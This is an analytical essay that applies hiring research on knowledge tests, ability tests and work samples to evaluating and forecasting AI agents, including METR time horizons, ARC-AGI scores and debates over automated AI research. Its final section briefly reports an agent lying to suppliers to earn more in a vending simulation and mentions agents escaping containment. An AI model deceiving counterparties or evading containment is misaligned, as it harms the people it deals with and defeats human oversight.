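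In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into two kinds. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind a series of strange shapes. Crystallized intelligence is what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary and arithmetic. Cattell thought that people use fluid intelligence to build crystallized intelligence, so someone who reasons well usually ends up knowing more. Fluid intelligence is close to adaptation, and crystallized intelligence resembles domain knowledge, although tests of it usually cover what most adults have had a chance to learn rather than the details of one trade.

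Hiring research seldom separates knowledge from general ability. It mostly uses general mental ability, the common factor that helps explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Murphy (2017), in *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?*, points out that the most widely used tests of general ability mix fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) with crystallized intelligence (learned knowledge and skills). When a study finds that "ability" predicts performance, some of that predictive power may therefore come from what people learned at school.

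In 1968, Paul Wernimont and John Campbell drew a second distinction, between signs and samples. A sign measures a general trait that an employer believes matters for the job, while a sample is a piece of the job itself. For someone applying to be an accountant, a puzzle test is a sign and a set of books to balance is a sample. By this standard, ARC-AGI-3's games are signs and GDPval's tasks are samples. A sample doesn't separate what applicants know from how well they think.

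### The figures

Psychologists usually summarise how well a hiring test predicts performance with a validity coefficient, r, the correlation between test scores and job performance. It is 0 if the scores don't help predict performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly. If r is .40, someone who scores one standard deviation above average, which is better than about 84% of applicants, will on average perform 0.4 standard deviations above average.

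It may be easier to think about two applicants picked at random. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the chance that the one with the higher score is also the better worker is:

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = .40 this comes to 63%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

For many years, the standard figures came from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998), who summarised 85 years of research. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) revised them.

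| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 63% |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | 61% |
| General mental ability | .51 | .31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions, often about how they handled a particular situation. Sackett and colleagues treat these interviews as an indirect way of sampling the job.

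Later data lowered the figure for ability again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and estimates it at .22. The older studies came mostly from manufacturing, where performance meant the amount and quality of a worker's output. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports one suggested explanation, that supervisors now also value teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on ability.

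Validity varies widely around these averages. In the middle 80% of settings, it ranges from about .13 to .49 for ability tests and from about .23 to .57 for job knowledge tests. Knowledge tests have the higher average, but there must be many workplaces where ability tests predict performance better.

Years in a job predict almost nothing about performance, while a test of what people know predicts it fairly well. Years measure exposure to the work, which is a poor substitute for testing what someone learned from it.

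### Why the estimates fell

Most of the revision comes from a dispute about one statistical correction, for what psychologists call range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will differ little and will correlate less with performance than they would have among all applicants. Similarly, height barely predicts scoring among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall.

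They correct for it by comparing how much scores vary in the two groups. Let u be the standard deviation among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. The usual formula for the corrected correlation is:

r′ = u × r / √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²)

If r is .25 among employees and applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much, r′ is about .36. If they vary only 1.05 times as much, it is about .26.

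Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object to how researchers used it. Some studies test applicants and measure their performance after hiring, so researchers can calculate u. But about 80% of studies test people who already have the job, and these studies provide no applicant scores. Earlier researchers took the average u from the applicant studies and applied it to both kinds. The employees in the other studies had rarely been hired based on the test being studied, so their scores probably varied nearly as much as applicants' scores. In the example, applying the average u to such a study would give .36 when the right answer was .26. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for estimating u.

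Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, replies that employers select for ability even without an ability test, because the degrees and interviews they require favour people with high ability. People also tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. Employees in one occupation will therefore be more alike in ability than the general population, and failing to correct for this makes ability look less important than it is.

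The first part of this must be right to some degree. But Sackett and colleagues calculated that, in studies of current employees, restriction becomes serious only when the employer's own selection method correlates above .70 with the test and the employer hires no more than one applicant in ten. It seems unlikely that most of the workplaces in these studies met both conditions. People's drift towards suitable jobs matters less, because an employer has to choose among those who apply, and the drift has already happened by then.

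Kulikowski's stronger objection is that ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs, and the two figures cover different levels of complexity. Schmidt and Hunter's correlation of .51 was for jobs of medium complexity, while the revised figure combines jobs of all complexity levels. This difference may explain some of the apparent fall.

Another commentary, *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023), objects to measuring performance by supervisors' ratings, as most studies do. It argues that low correlations with these ratings ignore ability's role in acquiring job knowledge. This is a fair reason not to treat .31 or .22 as the whole value of ability. However, knowledge tests are compared with the same ratings and still correlate at .40, so poor ratings alone don't explain why ability now ranks lower.

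### How ability becomes knowledge

The objection about acquiring knowledge goes back to Hunter, who used path analysis in the 1980s to study how ability affects performance. In path analysis, a researcher draws arrows from supposed causes to their effects and estimates a number for each arrow. This number is how many standard deviations the effect changes when the cause rises by one standard deviation and the other causes stay the same. Multiplying the numbers along a route gives the effect of that route.

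As an invented example, suppose the effect of ability on job knowledge is 0.6, the effect of knowledge on performance is 0.7, and the direct effect of ability on performance is 0.1. Ability's indirect effect through knowledge is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is most of its total effect of 0.52.

Hunter's 1983 analysis, which he developed further in 1986, combined 14 studies with 3,264 people and found that general ability mainly affected how much people knew about their jobs. That knowledge had a large effect on how well they did in work-sample tests and on the ratings their supervisors gave them. Once Hunter allowed for knowledge and work-sample results, ability had no direct effect on the ratings.

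*The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* (Palumbo, Miller and colleagues, 2005) found something similar in a simulated business. Two hundred students took an ability test and a job knowledge test, then dispatched trucks in a computer simulation. Knowledge predicted their results better than ability did, and ability affected results through its effect on knowledge. Few students have dispatched trucks, so the knowledge test probably measured mostly what they had recently learned.

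If Hunter is right, ability and knowledge are successive steps in one process, so "knowledge or ability?" is a slightly odd question for an employer. Knowledge can predict current performance better than ability does, even if ability is the reason people have that knowledge.

A large study of trainee pilots comes closer to separating knowledge from general ability. *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents* (Ree, Carretta and Teachout, 1995) analysed the records of 3,428 officers who completed a 53-week course. Before training, the officers had taken verbal and mathematical tests, which served as the measure of ability, and two tests of flying knowledge. During the course, they sat 11 written exams and flew six graded flights, three in a basic trainer and then three in a supersonic one. The examiners on these flights had not flown with them during lessons.

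Prior knowledge of flying directly improved the officers' early graded flights, but it had almost no effect on how much they learned in class. Classroom learning depended on ability and in turn improved their flying. Prior knowledge may still have had some lasting value, since officers who flew well early tended to fly well later.

These officers all began with little flying experience, so the study can't show how a veteran would compare with a talented novice. It also leaves out the roughly 22% who dropped out, some of whom may have had prior knowledge that didn't make up for slow learning.

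### Murphy's objections

Path analysis can estimate how strongly one variable affects another, but the researcher has to assume which affects which. Correlations alone can't show that ability produces knowledge. The influence could partly run the other way, particularly when the "ability" test includes vocabulary and mathematics, as the Air Force's did. A deeper problem, which Murphy raises, is that psychologists still disagree about whether general ability causes people to do well on many tests or merely summarises several distinct skills. If it is a summary, it may predict performance very well without explaining it.

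In an earlier paper, *Is the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Job Performance Stable Over Time?* (1989), Murphy also argued that cognitive ability is critical in transition stages, when people are learning new tasks, and matters less in maintenance stages, when they are doing familiar ones. A shop manager, for example, relies on it more in the first month on the job and again when the shop changes its ordering system.

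*The validity of general cognitive ability predicting job-specific performance is stable* covers 10,088 military personnel in 31 occupations. Ability predicted performance about equally well among newer and more experienced personnel, which seems to be evidence against Murphy's model. But his stages don't correspond neatly to years of service. If experienced personnel regularly take on unfamiliar duties, they keep going through transitions, so ability would continue to matter under his model too.

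Studies of games and music allow another check, because they measure skill more directly than supervisors do. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reviews many of them. Across 19 studies of chess, ability correlated only .22 with skill. The correlation with fluid intelligence was .33 among unranked players and .10 among ranked ones. Murphy might expect this difference, but nearly all the unranked players were children and nearly all the ranked ones were adults. Measures of chess-specific knowledge and skill usually have much higher correlations, which fits Chase and Simon's account of what masters see.

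A study of 263 Go players found a modest correlation between fluid intelligence and choosing good moves in test positions, but none between fluid intelligence and rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that strong players can steer a real game towards positions they know, while the test gave them unfamiliar ones. An AI agent may be able to do the same in an open-ended job. For example, an agent that runs a shop and chooses its own stock can stick to goods it understands.

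The review also covers a study of pianists in which the amount of practice they had done explained 45% of the differences in their sight-reading. Working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once, explained another 7.4%. Sight-reading therefore isn't a pure test of handling unfamiliar material. The pianists already knew how to read music, and their practice prepared them for pieces they had never seen.

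Working memory helped experienced and inexperienced pianists about equally, and a study of poker players found the same at different levels of poker knowledge. In these cases, the effects of ability and knowledge added together. An AI agent can fail to use what it knows, which is a reason to expect that the effects don't simply add together in agents. If so, evaluators couldn't measure an agent's ability by subtracting the effect of knowledge from its performance.

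### When applicants have nothing to show yet

Sackett and colleagues note an important limit on their ranking, which is that job knowledge tests and work samples don't suit applicants who will learn the job after they are hired. Testing school leavers on an airline's booking system would be pointless if the airline plans to teach it to them. Ability has long been a strong predictor of success in training, with older estimates averaging around .50. Sackett and colleagues say it remains the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, but add that nobody had yet re-examined those estimates in light of the range-restriction problem.

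Employers rarely have to choose between knowledge and general ability, even when applicants are experienced. Sackett and colleagues compared combinations of six measures, including ability tests and structured interviews but not job knowledge tests. Dropping ability tests reduced the validity of the whole set from .66 to .46 with the old figures, but only from .61 to .56 with the revised ones. Ability tests still improve prediction, but by much less than psychologists used to think.

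In *Interpreting validity evidence*, a commentary on this work, Murphy calls the search for the single best predictor a horse race and says it should stop. Employers nearly always use several measures, and they want different things from their staff. Two firms with identical jobs could reasonably prefer different tests if one cares mainly about individual output and the other about cooperation.

### When the applicant is a model

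Hiring research is based on human applicants, and this matters most for what an employer can infer from knowledge. Suppose two trainees each read 1,000 pages about retailing, and one retains four facts a page while the other retains two. The first now knows 4,000 facts and the second 2,000, so a quiz would correctly identify the better learner. Now suppose a developer trains one model on 1,000 pages and another on 10,000, and the first retains four facts a page while the second retains only one. The second model now knows 10,000 facts and the first 4,000, so a quiz would rank the slower learner higher.

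People's exposure is only roughly comparable, because some applicants went to better schools or paid for coaching. But time limits how much anyone can practice, whereas OpenAI Five had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice at Dota 2. Developers choose how much material a model sees and can increase it many times over. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment suggests that this choice can matter a lot, since newer models' lead on two benchmarks almost vanished after every model received the same extra training.

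Exposure has such a large effect on an agent's knowledge that the arrow from learning ability to knowledge in Hunter's diagram becomes a poor guide to how well the agent learns. The arrow from knowledge to performance is more likely to hold, because tax law is as useful to an accountant who learned it slowly as to one who learned it quickly. An agent's knowledge is therefore still a reason to expect good work in a familiar job, but a much weaker reason to expect that the agent can learn an unfamiliar one.

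Even the link from knowledge to performance may be weaker in models than in people. Someone who knows that rotten food is dangerous will normally avoid eating it, but five of the language models in BALROG identified the danger when asked and still ate rotten food in the game. In people, a knowledge test predicts performance slightly better than a work sample does. For agents, the work sample could well be the better predictor, because it requires the agent to use its knowledge and a knowledge test doesn't.

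Tests of general ability also lose some of their value for AI models. Sackett and colleagues note that job applicants can improve their job knowledge through study more easily than their general ability. But a developer can raise a model's puzzle score with mass practice, and the ARC Prize Foundation suspects this has happened with its own tests. Work samples are somewhat safer. Training a model on a wide range of realistic accounting tasks makes an accounting test a worse measure of adaptation, but it probably also makes the model better at accounting.

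Because of range restriction, a hiring study can only detect the importance of qualities that vary among applicants. Nearly every applicant can remember on Tuesday what happened on Monday, so no hiring study will find that this predicts performance, even though most jobs require it. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. Evaluators can't use the human figures to decide how much weight to put on such a gap, and a model could do very well on both a knowledge test and a reasoning test while lacking an ability that nearly every human employee has.

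For these reasons, an evaluator shouldn't apply the figures of .40 or .31 to AI agents, or assume that knowledge must predict their performance better than ability because it does on average in people. The advice about choosing a test applies better to agents. Someone who knows what job an agent will do should test it on realistic pieces of that job, preferably long ones. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do while briefly observed, from typical performance over months. An agent that passes a day-long task may still stop restocking a shop halfway through the year, as some did in MerchantBench.

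Range restriction also affects comparisons between AI models. If an evaluator looks only at the five best models and finds that their knowledge scores don't predict their earnings in a simulated shop, this may just mean that all five know plenty about shops. Including weaker models would show whether knowledge matters, but the result would be harder to interpret because weaker models tend to be worse at nearly everything.

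The limit that Sackett and colleagues place on knowledge tests applies to many agents too. An agent that knows more accounting than any human applicant may still, like a trainee, have to learn how a particular firm works. A test of accounting knowledge doesn't measure how well it would learn that. The firm could test this by giving the agent a month of old records and seeing whether its work on the following month's accounts improves.

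## Which of the two better forecasts autonomous AI?

Testing an agent on a month of old records can help forecast how well it will do one firm's accounts. People also want much broader forecasts, such as which jobs agents will take over, when AI will be able to do AI research, and how agents will behave in situations nobody prepared them for. Knowledge and adaptation matter to different degrees in each case.

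### How much of the work is unfamiliar?

Suppose agent A scores 80 on familiar work and 20 on unfamiliar work, while agent B scores 55 and 50. Which one does better depends on the mix of work. If a share f of the work is familiar, A averages 80f + 20(1 − f) and B averages 55f + 50(1 − f), so A has the higher average only if more than about 55% of the work is familiar.

That share can change as automation proceeds. A firm might have 100 hours of work a week, 90 of them familiar. A averages 74 across all 100 hours, and B averages 54.5. If simple software then takes over 80 of the familiar hours, half of the remaining 20 hours are unfamiliar, and B leads 52.5 to 50. Work can also become more familiar as people write about it and developers train models on what they wrote.

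Averages work well for separate tasks, but one mistake can ruin a long task. Suppose all 100 steps of a task must go right, and an agent succeeds at 99% of familiar steps and 80% of unfamiliar ones. If the steps are independent and k of them are unfamiliar, its chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ × 0.8ᵏ.

| Unfamiliar steps | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 10 | 4% |

If ten of the 100 steps are unfamiliar, perfect performance on the other 90 would raise the chance of completing the task to only 11%. Raising the success rate on the unfamiliar steps from 80% to 95% would instead raise it to 24%. But if every step is familiar, adaptation adds nothing, and going from 99% to 99.9% success per step raises the chance from 37% to 90%.

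Real steps aren't independent. An agent may get every order from a supplier right or every one wrong, depending on whether it understands the supplier's terms, which makes complete success more likely than the formula implies. Agents also repair some of their mistakes. If this agent repaired half of its failures of both kinds, its chance with ten unfamiliar steps would be 22%. A few unfamiliar steps would still account for most of the risk.

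### Jobs that people have written about

The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests that exclude knowledge, but its forecast of automation relies heavily on it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current reasoning models can automate any domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct, as when a program passes or fails its tests. The foundation expects developers to start where they can make a profit, because gathering the data and building the checkers is expensive.

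Software fits this forecast well. Epoch's attempt to automate its staff's work also fits, since models did better at coding than at jobs that called for judgement. GDPval fits less well, because models already match or beat professionals in most comparisons even though no program can check whether a quotation or a set of slides is good. Exact feedback probably speeds up automation without being strictly necessary.

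The condition about knowledge is also rather loose, because if a model fails in some trade, the foundation can always say that the model didn't know enough about that trade. To make the condition a real forecast, someone would have to first measure the model's knowledge of several trades and then predict where it would succeed.

GPT-6 Astra provides a rough test of the alternative, forecasting performance in documented jobs from adaptation. Under the same standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3 as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If poor adaptation were the main limit on models' performance at work, Astra's work performance should also have improved greatly.

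GPT-6 Astra did not outperform its predecessor, at least on the first independent tests. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 points on its general index, compared with 66 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the firm's version of GDPval, Astra scored about 80 Elo points lower than its predecessor. Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, converts a rating gap into an expected win rate. With an 80-point gap, graders would be expected to prefer Astra's work about 39% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(80/400)) ≈ 0.39).

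Epoch AI's index shows a similar pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

One pair of models isn't enough to answer the question, and some of the early results came from incomplete tests. OpenAI also describes Astra as the best model for software engineering and professional work. But a developer or customer who had used Astra's score in unfamiliar games to forecast its performance at office work would have expected a much larger gain than Artificial Analysis found.

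### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, forecasts autonomy without trying to separate knowledge from adaptation. It pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

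Horizons depend heavily on the required reliability. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that GPT-6 can work independently for 12 hours at 50% reliability, but only 70 minutes at 80%. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a β of about 0.59, which implies a horizon of about 18 minutes at 90%.

The model's reported 50% horizon is 12 hours, and its 80% horizon is 70 minutes. If every minute of work carried the same small risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be 12 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 3.9 hours, which is more than three times the reported figure. So the model must fail at some quite short tasks for reasons other than their length. Unfamiliar steps could be one reason, but unclear instructions or difficulty with images would have the same effect.

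METR's human reference is a skilled person who knows the field but is new to the project. In a small experiment on METR's own code, outside programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes an outsider 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

An agent and an outsider both lack local context, so comparing them can't show how much that lack hurts performance. The comparison is fair for a firm choosing between an agent and a contractor. A firm considering replacing an employee of ten years should expect less from the agent than its horizon suggests, unless the firm can pass on to the agent what that employee knows.

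Prior knowledge can also lengthen a model's time horizon. Suppose a programmer spends three hours reading about an unfamiliar library and one hour writing code. METR would count this as a four-hour task, but a model that learned the library in training only has to write the code.

Even so, extrapolating horizons has worked fairly well. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at CBMM, an MIT research centre, used a doubling time of about seven months to predict that in early 2027 a model would do a full day's intellectual work with 50% reliability. If Huxiu's figure is comparable, GPT-6 reached that level several months earlier than predicted.

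GPT-5 fell short of the eight-hour horizon that Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had considered possible if progress was very fast. The essay therefore concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2029 was substantially less likely.

Extrapolation doesn't require a theory of why models improve, but without one, we can't tell whether the trend applies to real jobs. It predicts success on tasks like METR's, which are mostly self-contained and easy to score, and real jobs may require a different mix of knowledge and adaptation.

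### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes a well-known argument for putting more weight on adaptation. AI developers were paying experts to write practice tasks and build training environments so that models could learn to browse the web or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He pointed out that people don't rehearse every program they might one day have to use.

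Patel's main example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a separate training program for every small task in every laboratory would cost more than it saved. In his view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to build such programs for them.

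Whether he is right depends on how many laboratories can use the same training program. Suppose the program costs $50,000 and saves each laboratory an hour a week, at $50 an hour. It would pay for itself in about 19 years if one laboratory used it, and in about ten weeks if 100 did. Building in knowledge therefore makes sense for tasks that are the same in many places, which leaves local tasks to systems that can learn on the spot.

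Patel agreed that it makes sense to teach a model once how to use common tools such as browsers, but he thought people underrated how much of most jobs is specific to one company or situation. He forecast that within a year developers would make some progress on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, but that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years.

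I don't think the dilemma is as sharp as he made it. A developer may build in skills because customers want them now, even if it expects models to learn for themselves in three years. Employers also train people who could eventually work things out alone. Heavy spending on preparation suggests that developers didn't expect self-directed learning within months, but it is weak evidence about 2030.

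Patel also used the economy as evidence. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI developers' revenue about four orders of magnitude lower. He rejected some people's explanation that such gaps exist because firms are slow to adopt new technology. He argued that skilled immigrants join the economy at once, and that an AI that could learn as they do would be even easier to take on because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes.

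Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on adoption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will largely set the pace of its effects. If they are right, even a perfect test of adaptation would forecast what agents can do much better than what firms will let them do. If missing abilities are the main obstacle to adoption, it should speed up soon after agents learn to pick up a firm's habits, but if organisations are the obstacle, it should stay slow until managers make changes such as redesigning jobs and reassigning responsibility for mistakes.

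Memory is improving, but agents often don't carry what they work out in one task over to the next. 虎嗅网 notes that GPT-6 invents useful shorthand in an unfamiliar environment but loses it when the task ends, so the model would have to invent it again the next time.

### What ARC's scores foretold

The ARC Prize Foundation believes its own tests have been good predictors. *ARC-AGI-3* says the first two versions signalled the arrival of reasoning models and useful coding agents between late 2024 and late 2025. It also says ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark of its time to identify precisely when leading models began to reason about unfamiliar problems.

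Part of this record is impressive. People were right to conclude from larger models' low scores on ARC-AGI-1 that size alone wouldn't produce reasoning. For years, models became larger and much better at most tests but barely improved on this one. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path* puts GPT-4.5, a very large model, at about 10%. A program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations had reached about 20% in 2020. OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored about 76% in December 2024, and coding agents spread quickly over the following year.

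The claim that ARC gave the only signal of this change is harder to accept. In September 2024, three months before o3's result on ARC, OpenAI announced an earlier reasoning model, o1. It solved about 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The change was therefore already visible in contest mathematics, a thoroughly documented domain.

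Low ARC scores have been poor guides to how long a weakness will last. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, o3 scored about 3% on that test in April 2025. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited models' nearly flat scores on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that the length of tasks AI can do was not reliably doubling for the kinds of task models find hard. The essay was right that the choice of tasks affects the trend, but within about a year of the test's release, a Google model had scored 84.6% on it.

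Low ARC scores did not rule out automation. When the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, models were already doing well on GDPval. ARC scores have therefore been more useful for noticing a new kind of ability than for forecasting how much documented work a model can do without that ability.

Chollet brought his AGI forecast forward after Astra, having found progress twice as fast as he had expected, according to Pixel Magazine, which cites The Decoder. The report gives no new date. The factor of two seems to refer to progress on ARC-AGI-3, not progress toward AGI. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by intenex quotes Chollet as having expected a leading model to master the test in "about a year", but it took six months.

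Chollet had qualified that estimate by saying the timing would depend on how far developers targeted the test. The early result could therefore reflect faster adaptation, heavier preparation or both, and only faster adaptation would be a strong reason to expect AGI sooner. Different harnesses also make scores hard to compare. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including TNW, compared Astra's score from one harness with Sol's from another.

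### Are proofs adaptation or knowledge?

In 2026, AI's results in mathematics have shortened forecasts more than its results in any game. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed to start worrying once AI solved major mathematical problems, including the Millennium Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. He says this has now happened. In November 2026, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous Millennium Problem.

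These results aren't recall, because no text contained the proofs, but they don't fit the definition of adaptation very well either. In an unfamiliar game, an agent has to discover the rules and the goal. A mathematician working on an open problem already has the rules of logic and a statement to prove, and has to find a proof that nobody knows.

Chollet's formula handles open mathematical problems badly. It measures how much of a solution an agent is missing by the length of the shortest program that could supply the rest. For any provable statement, a very short program can do this by checking every possible string of symbols in order until it finds a valid proof. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but the formula counts only its length. Read literally, the formula implies that an agent is missing almost none of the solution to any open problem. The difficulty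 is finding a proof in a reasonable time, which takes good judgement about what to try.

Knowledge guides that judgement, much as chess masters see good moves at once because they know many positions. A model that has read most of published mathematics can also notice that a method from one field might work in another, which few people know enough to do. The exact feedback then lets it discard bad attempts. The work can still be expensive. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, at up to $300 per attempt, and that further runs outside the official score cost more than $220,000.

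So in a documented domain with exact feedback, a knowledgeable model can do more than routine work and go well beyond anything in its training data. This supports the ARC Prize Foundation's two conditions, although few people in 2025 would have guessed how far models could get by meeting them.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about ordinary jobs. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on the habits of a particular office, and a checker can confirm it in minutes, whereas a marketing plan depends on one firm's customers, and nobody may know for a year whether it worked. Even within mathematics, some contributions are hard to check. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos as 3Blue1Brown, discuss how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough.

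Astra's results can't separate the two explanations, because OpenAI reports near-perfect scores for it on both unfamiliar games and a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Forecasters would learn more from a model that did very well on one and badly on the other.

Aaronson complains about people who respond to each new success by saying it never really counted and then naming something harder. Dwarkesh Patel defends some of this. He wrote that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. When it didn't, he concluded that work requires more than he had realised. Both have a point, but in the dispute over prior knowledge, anyone can call a domain documented after a model succeeds in it. Someone who thinks adaptation is what matters should therefore say beforehand which successes would show it.

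### Can AI do AI research?

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have guessed that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks this would fit so much progress into a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include AI's progress in domains where answers are easy to check, and evidence that AI is already speeding up research at the leading developers. For the speed-up, he cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic.

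Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and that people are wrong to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His view of AI research has changed, though. In 2025, he considered the suggestion that developers would first build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make AI learn from experience. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that had defeated people for decades, but his new forecast requires something close to that.

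One weakness of the old objection is that a system may not need an ability to build another system that has it, just as people build aeroplanes although they can't fly. Whether an AI system can build a more capable one depends on how much AI research resembles mathematics. Some of it does, because the methods are largely public, code either runs or fails, and researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate. But a large experiment can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and a higher benchmark score may only mean that the model has learned the benchmark. In Epoch's pilot test, GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its own experiment for a discovery.

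Local context matters in AI research too, since each developer has private code and a long record of failed ideas. But an AI developer can train its models on its own records, which a hospital or a shop usually can't do. Prior knowledge may therefore help more in automating AI research than in automating most other jobs, even if models remain poor at learning during a task.

Other forecasters accept much of this but expect a longer wait. In Patel's (2026) discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Yet he expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and will control robots that fold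 laundry at about human speed.

Erdil's forecasts imply that broad success at games could come more than a decade before full automation. If he is right about both, a high score across thousands of games, many of them unfamiliar, would be a poor sign that AI was about to take over most work. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so the coming year should help test both views.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This directly challenges Patel's last step, because an automated researcher could make models very good at tasks a computer can check while they improve much more slowly at the work of managers, teachers and diplomats.

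The need for real-world experience may be another limit. Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* discusses Narayanan's argument that systems such as self-driving cars have to encounter real failures to learn from them. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Better adaptation would weaken this limit by letting a system learn from, say, three accidents instead of 3,000, but the system would still have to wait for those three to happen.

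### Situations nobody prepared for

The case for adaptation as a predictor is strongest when nobody knows what an agent will face. Test designers can't write knowledge questions about situations they never imagined, but they can at least check whether an agent copes with surprise by testing it in several unfamiliar environments. The surprises in existing tests are mild, though, since even ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Astra builds useful models of the games it plays, and says the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects plenty of trouble in open-ended tasks.

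He may have in mind the sort of trouble 虎嗅网 describes at a small San Francisco store that an AI agent ran on its own. The agent fell behind on the rent, approved staff holidays without thinking, and lost $62,000 in four months. Rent and holidays are familiar subjects that a model could explain, but it was difficult to handle them together with everything else in a business that had no set endpoint.

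Even a perfect adaptation score would show only how well an agent can pursue a goal in a new situation. A regulator also needs to know which goal the agent will pursue and which methods it will consider acceptable. Claude Opus 4.6 made more money than its rivals in Vending-Bench 2 partly by lying to suppliers. A less adaptable agent with the same tendencies would probably have done less harm.

Greater adaptability can make behaviour harder to forecast. An agent that relies on familiar patterns tends to fail in ways that an evaluator can guess, as when GPT-5.5 treated a new game as Breakout. An adaptable agent may find an approach that neither its developer nor its evaluator thought of. Aaronson lists agents breaking out of containment among the warning signs that have now appeared. Escaping would normally require both general knowledge of computer security and the ability to find a particular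 system's weaknesses. An evaluator who tests for only one could miss the danger, and testing for both would still not show whether the agent would try to escape.
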